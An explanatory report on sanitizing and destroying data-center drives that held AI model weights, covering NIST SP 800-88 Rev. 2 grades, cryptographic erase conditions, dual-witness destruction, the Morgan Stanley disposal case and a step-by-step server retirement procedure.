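Decommissioning can empty a whole data hall in a few weeks, whereas failed drives are removed one at a time. Contractors often do the work, the owner has little further use for the equipment, and no recipient is waiting to report a missing drive. Receipts and overdue alarms therefore offer little protection, and the company needs other proof that the data on each drive is gone.

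### Clear, purge and destroy

The main US guide to erasing data is NIST SP 800-88. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) wrote its second revision, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which NIST published in final form on September 26, 2025, to replace the 2014 edition. It has three grades of sanitization:

- **Clear** uses ordinary commands to overwrite the data or reset the device. It stops someone who plugs in the drive and runs recovery software.
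- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory, but can leave the drive usable. The trade association SNIA lists overwriting, cryptographic erase and block erase (a command that makes a flash drive erase its own cells) as purge techniques.
- **Destroy** also defeats a laboratory, and leaves the drive unusable. Melting and incineration are examples.

The choice depends on how sensitive the data are and where the drive is going next. Connolly summarizes the advice in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, written for Blancco, a company that sells erasure software.

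| Sensitivity of the data | Drive stays in the organization | Drive leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Purge if possible, otherwise clear | Purge |
| Moderate | Purge | Purge |
| High | Purge | Destroy |

The US government rates data as highly sensitive if their disclosure could have a severe or catastrophic effect. Frontier model weights would qualify, so a drive that held them in readable form should be physically destroyed before it leaves the company.

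New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, is stricter about purging. Its *Media Handling* (2025) states that nobody can sanitize a drive that held Secret or Top Secret data well enough to lower its classification below Secret. Agencies can reuse such a drive at Secret or above, with a label warning that only destruction can lower its classification further. A drive also takes on the classification of any more highly classified system it was connected to, until someone confirms that no classified data reached it. An AI company could apply the same presumption to every drive that has been inside a Weight Enclave.

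The New Zealand rules do not require agencies to register a drive fixed inside a machine if they have registered the machine. A company should not copy this exception, because when the machine is scrapped, its record may not show how many drives should come out of it.

### What changed from the 2014 edition

The 2014 edition of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* had tables of instructions for each type of device. According to its announcement, the 2025 edition drops these, except for the guidance on cryptographic erase. It refers readers to the industry standard IEEE 2883, NSA specifications or another standard that their organization has approved. The new edition is mostly about running a sanitization program, including how far to trust a vendor's claim that its erase command works.

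A disposal contract with only the requirement "sanitize to NIST 800-88" no longer specifies a technique for a solid-state drive. The company should name the technique, the standard and the grade in the contract.

The new edition also discourages overwriting drives several times and relying on degaussing, which scrambles a magnetic disk with a strong magnetic field. Some companies still overwrite repeatedly to follow an old Defense Department standard, though Connolly notes that this is unnecessary for some media. Others rely on degaussing, but it no longer counts as destruction and never worked on flash memory.

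NIST distinguishes verification, which means checking whether the erase operation finished properly, from validation, which means checking whether the target data are gone. A drive can pass verification but fail validation if, for example, the technician chose an erase method that doesn't suit flash.

*The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard, January 2026) lists what counts as "proof" of sanitization among the open questions.

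### Why overwriting misses data on flash drives

A hard disk usually writes new data over the old data in the same place. Flash memory can't, because a chip has to erase a large block of cells before it can write to any of them again. Instead, the drive's controller writes the new version to an empty location, updates an internal map, and leaves the old version in place until it erases the block. To make room for this and to replace cells that wear out, manufacturers put more flash in a drive than they advertise.

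An overwriting program can reach only the advertised space. Take a drive sold as 7.68 TB with 8 tebibytes of flash inside, a plausible combination:

8 × 1.10 TB = 8.80 TB

8.80 TB − 7.68 TB = 1.12 TB

The hidden space could hold more than half of a 2 TB model, or two complete copies compressed to four bits per parameter. Much less would normally survive because the controller keeps erasing old blocks, but the overwriting program cannot check how much remains. BitRaser, another seller of erasure software, lists this problem among the factors that make sanitization fail under Revision 2.

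A drive's built-in erase command can reach the hidden cells, but it doesn't always work. In 2011, Michael Wei and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, erased solid-state drives and then read the flash chips directly. Of the seven drives whose built-in erase command they could check, only four carried it out reliably, and one reported success with all its data still intact. Overwriting a whole drive twice usually removed everything, but not always.

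Those drives are now old, and the industry has since written better standards for the command. Still, a company should read back some of its erased drives. According to BitRaser, Revision 2 does not call for elaborate sampling of a drive's contents unless the organization requires it, so the company has to set this rule itself. If 1% of drives falsely report success, reading back 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one such drive.

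### When cryptographic erase is sound

Cryptographic erase (CE) destroys the key and leaves the encrypted data on the drive. NIST's glossary entry for CE gives two definitions. In the older one, the destroyed key is the one that encrypts the data. The newer one, from Revision 2, covers any key that protects the data's confidentiality, so destroying a key-encryption key can count too.

The method takes seconds, however large the drive is. Unlike shredding the drive, destroying every copy of the key also makes a thief's earlier copy of the encrypted drive useless, provided that the thief never got the key.

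It is sound only under three conditions:

1. **Encryption was on from the first write.** If someone turned it on later, readable data from before may remain in the hidden cells.
2. **The company knows where every copy of the key is.** BitRaser notes that cryptographic erase may be unsuitable if anyone has backed up the key or stored it outside the drive. NIST now explains when externally managed keys are potentially acceptable.
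3. **Someone has verified that the keys are gone.** Reading the drive proves little, because well-encrypted data look random both before and after. The evidence has to come from wherever the keys were, such as a hardware security module's (HSM's) signed record that it zeroized them, and from a failed attempt to decrypt the drive with each backup.

The second condition is the hardest to meet, because careful companies back up their keys. If a key exists in five places and each copy independently has a 99% chance of being properly destroyed, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

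If one key-encryption key encrypts the data keys for 1,000 drives and the company retires ten, destroying that key would also make the other 990 unreadable. Erasing only the ten encrypted data keys isn't reliable if they are stored on the drives' own flash, where old versions may remain. The company could give each rack its own key-encryption key and destroy that key along with the rack. Otherwise, it has to re-encrypt the data keys of the 990 drives under a new key before destroying the old one.

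A drive may also have more keys than people expect, and the erase command has to destroy all of them. Most self-encrypting drives use a form of AES called XTS-AES. According to Chandramouli and colleagues, a 2025 revision of the XTS-AES standard recommends encrypting no more than one tebibyte with a single key and sets a maximum of 256 tebibytes. A 245 TB drive holds about 223 tebibytes, so it could stay under the maximum with one key but would need 223 keys to follow the recommendation.

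The same presentation lists two designs that could help. A Trusted Computing Group specification lets outside parties hold keys that control a drive's sanitization and access to its encryption key. If two people each held one of those keys, neither could open the drive alone. L.O.C.K., an open design for drive encryption, includes sanitization that uses fuses to permanently change the chip.

Connolly notes that Revision 2 also urges caution with data that must stay secret for a long time, because future computers might break the encryption. For weights, a company should therefore erase the keys and then destroy the drive.

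### Who has to be present

Destruction is an ideal opportunity for theft because everyone expects the drive to disappear. Witnesses can't tell from the fragments which drives were destroyed, so they have to check the drives beforehand.

Under the U.S. Navy's 2017 rules on routine destruction (Article 540 of its key-management manual), two authorized people destroy the material together and both sign the record. When an account destroys its own holdings, the manager or an alternate normally does it with a witness. The witness is a designated role with its own training requirements and duties, so the manager can't ask just anyone to do it.

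In Australia's Information Security Manual, *ISM-0372* requires at least two cleared people to supervise the destruction of media that store accountable material, meaning material under especially strict rules for access and movement. The rule goes back to at least 2008 and covers accountable material at every level of classification. Related controls require the supervisors to watch the media up to the point of destruction and sign a certificate, and forbid agencies to outsource the work. Other media need only one supervisor.

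NIST's version, MP-6(7), is an optional addition to its main sanitization control. It requires dual authorization to sanitize whichever media the organization has chosen. In its explanation, NIST calls for two technically qualified people, partly to prevent errors and false claims that a drive was sanitized. None of NIST's standard baselines includes MP-6(7), so a company that only follows a baseline will not have it.

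The three rules address different weaknesses. Dual authorization prevents one administrator from wiping a drive without approval, perhaps to hide evidence, while the Navy and Australian rules require people to be physically present with the drive. A company should require both dual authorization and two witnesses, who should know what a startup drive looks like and where to find one inside a server.

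### How small the pieces have to be

The NSA (2026) issued its current manual on sanitizing storage devices on February 19, 2026. The 2020 edition required solid-state drives to be reduced to particles with edges of about 2 mm, or burned to ash. Hard disks could be destroyed the same way, or erased with an approved degausser and then physically damaged at the platters. A company should take its limits from the 2026 edition, but 2 mm is a useful size for estimating what a fragment could contain.

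In 2024, Samsung described a flash chip that stores 28.5 gigabits per square millimeter. A fragment measuring 2 mm by 2 mm has an area of 4 mm²:

4 × 28.5 gigabits = 114 gigabits, or about 14 GB

That is enough for 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 0.7% of a trillion-parameter model. Manufacturers sometimes stack 32 chips in a single package. If a fragment somehow kept all 32 layers together at that density, it would hold about 456 GB. A hard-disk platter with 3 TB on its two sides has roughly 11,000 mm² of recording surface, so a fragment of the same size holds only about 2 GB.

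Reading data from a fragment would be extremely difficult because the wiring is broken, each cell holds only a tiny charge, and the controller scrambled the data and spread it across many chips. A thief would also have to find the right fragments among those from all the other drives. If the data was encrypted and the key is gone, even a perfect reading would yield only unreadable ciphertext.

Coarse shredding is much more dangerous. A flash package may be less than 20 mm long, so a shredder that cuts 20 mm pieces can let one through whole. A package with 32 two-terabit chips holds 8 TB, enough for four copies of a 2 TB model. Connolly and BitRaser both report that Revision 2 reserves shredding and pulverizing for the least sensitive data. Their companies sell the alternative to shredding, but these capacity figures support the restriction. A contract should state the maximum particle size,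 and the witnesses should measure some of the particles.

### Morgan Stanley's data centers

The best-known failure of this kind in the financial industry began in 2016, when Morgan Stanley closed two data centers that served its wealth management business. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the firm had hired a moving and storage company to decommission thousands of hard drives and servers, some of which held customers' personal information. The company had no experience in destroying data, and Morgan Stanley failed to monitor its work.

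The movers sold thousands of the devices to another company, and some eventually appeared on an internet auction site with the data still on them. In October 2017, an IT consultant in Oklahoma who had bought some of the drives emailed Morgan Stanley that he could read its data. The firm recovered some of the devices, but not the vast majority.

When the firm replaced servers in its local offices and branches, a reconciliation of the records also showed that 42 servers were missing, all potentially holding unencrypted customer data. The servers had come with encryption, but the firm hadn't switched it on for years.

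In October 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, fined two Morgan Stanley banks $60 million. The regulator criticized how the banks had chosen and supervised the vendor, and found that they had not kept an appropriate inventory of the customer data on the devices. The SEC's $35 million penalty followed in September 2022, for failures that affected about 15 million customers. Six states settled for another $6.5 million in 2023.

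The missing custody step was reconciliation at the point of destruction. Nobody at Morgan Stanley matched each drive that left against proof that it had been wiped or destroyed. With that check, the firm could have discovered the problem within days, when it might still have recovered most of the equipment, instead of learning about it from a stranger more than a year later.

A frontier AI company could easily hire a reputable disposal firm that subcontracts the work. The contract should forbid subcontracting and resale without written permission, and the drives should be destroyed before the disposal firm takes anything away.

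### Certificates and cloud operators

Disposal firms usually provide a certificate. According to BitRaser, its main contents under Revision 2 include the drive's manufacturer, model and serial number; the method, technique and tool used; how the result was verified; and the names and signatures of the people responsible. The certificate now also records validation.

A destruction certificate doesn't prove that anyone checked the drives, because a contractor can print 500 serial numbers from the customer's list without looking at a single drive. The company should build its list from scans made at the machine as each drive goes in, and add both witnesses' names, the time, the particle size and the custody log entry number.

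Large cloud operators wipe or destroy many drives, and they publish some of their rules for doing so. Amazon Web Services states that it keeps control of media that held customer data until it has securely decommissioned them using techniques from NIST SP 800-88. Microsoft also follows NIST's guidelines, destroys drives it can't wipe, and keeps a record of the destruction.

An older Google security white paper has the most useful detail. One authorized employee overwrites the whole drive with zeros and reads it back, and a second employee inspects the result. Google logs the outcome by serial number and audits every site weekly. If it can't erase a drive, it locks the drive up until it can destroy it. The overwriting step suits hard disks better than flash, but the second inspection and weekly audit would work for either.

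These are the operators' own accounts, which customers can normally confirm only through auditors' reports. An AI company that rents its servers could ask for disposal records for each drive that held its weights. If the operator refuses, the company can encrypt everything with keys it controls and destroy those keys when it leaves.

### Retiring a server that held weights

No published standard gives a procedure for retiring an AI server, so the procedure here adapts the rules above. It assumes the company has another good copy of anything it wants to keep.

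1. While the server is still running, two people have it report the serial number of every drive, including the startup drives. They compare the list with the custody register.
2. A weight custodian and a security officer from another department withdraw the server's access to the key service. They then destroy the keys that protect only its drives.
3. Two operators run each drive's purge command and read back a sample. Drives that fail stay on the list for destruction.
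4. Two technicians remove every part that can hold data, check each label against the reported serial number, and put the parts straight into a locked container.
5. Someone who took no part in the removal compares the register, the server's report and the scanned labels. Any difference stops the work.
6. Two witnesses from different departments scan each drive at the machine, on site, and watch it go in.
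7. The witnesses inspect the fragments and sign the certificate. Only then does the register show the drive as destroyed.
8. The company resets the security chip and management controller, reinstalls clean firmware, removes the accelerators from its list of approved hardware and releases what is left.

Destroying the encryption keys first means that anyone who steals a drive later gets only ciphertext. This does not protect a drive that held unencrypted weights, which is one reason to purge such a drive before anyone removes it from the rack.

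Suppose that the company is retiring a rack of eight servers, each with eight data drives and two startup drives:

| Source | Drives |
|---|---|
| Custody register | 80 |
| Servers' own reports | 78 |
| Labels scanned after removal | 80 |

Two drives are dead and could not report, which explains the total of 78. The other totals match, but one scanned serial number is not in the register and one registered drive is missing, which a simple count would not have shown. A technician may have replaced a drive months ago without logging it, or someone may have stolen a drive and left another in its slot. The company has to treat the missing drive as lost until someone finds it.

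A thief could also put a copy of a good drive's label on a broken drive, send the broken drive to be destroyed and keep the good one. Checking labels against the electronic serial numbers in step 4 prevents this for drives that still work. Dead drives need closer watching because the label may be the only evidence that identifies them.

The extra work is modest. A site with 12,500 such servers has 125,000 drives. If scanning and feeding each one takes a minute, destroying them all takes about 2,080 hours, or 4,170 staff hours with two witnesses. Over a five-year hardware life, that is less than half of one full-time job. A site too small to own a disintegrator can have a contractor bring one, as long as the machine meets the required particle size and two of the site's own employees still scan the drives.

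### Destruction or reuse

Destroying working drives is wasteful, and storage specialists increasingly object to it. Chandramouli and colleagues call destruction the most certain method but an expensive one, and say many organizations find it less and less acceptable.

Most of the environmental impact of destroying a drive comes from making its replacement. In 2022, the computer scientists Swamit Tannu and Prashant Nair estimated that manufacturing flash storage emits about 0.16 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per gigabyte. That is about 1.2 tonnes for a 7.68 TB drive, or 123,000 tonnes for 100,000 drives. Emissions per gigabyte are probably lower for newer, denser chips. A used drive has only part of its life left, so reselling it prevents less than one new drive's worth of emissions.

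Electricity use at the same site causes far more emissions than the drives do. If each of the site's 12,500 servers draws 10 kilowatts and the grid emits 0.35 kg per kilowatt-hour, powering the servers causes about 1.9 million tonnes of emissions over five years. The drives' emissions are roughly 6% of that, which is still a large amount.

Resale income is a weak argument for keeping the drives intact. If used drives fetched $300 each, selling 100,000 would bring in $30 million, or 1% of what the site's accelerators cost. A frontier model leaked from a single badly erased drive could cost far more than that.

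Selling the accelerators and the rest of the server makes much more sense. They account for most of the value, and they can't contain a model once the company has removed the parts that store data. Microsoft reported reusing or recycling 90.9% of its servers and components in 2024, so a company can reuse or recycle most of its hardware while still destroying some of its drives.

Reusing drives inside the company is the best compromise. A purged drive can go back into the same enclave, where nobody outside handles it, and stay there until it wears out. A company that keeps its drives for seven years instead of five needs almost 30% fewer replacements a year.

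A company should use a drive to carry weights between sites only once, then destroy it. The NSA (2019) similarly limits magnetic and solid-state removable media to a single data transfer, partly because its sanitization methods destroy the media.

At lower security levels, a company can defensibly purge and resell drives that have held only ciphertext, if it can show that the encryption was always on and that every key is gone. At SL5 it should destroy them anyway, because a state intelligence service can buy used drives and keep them indefinitely.
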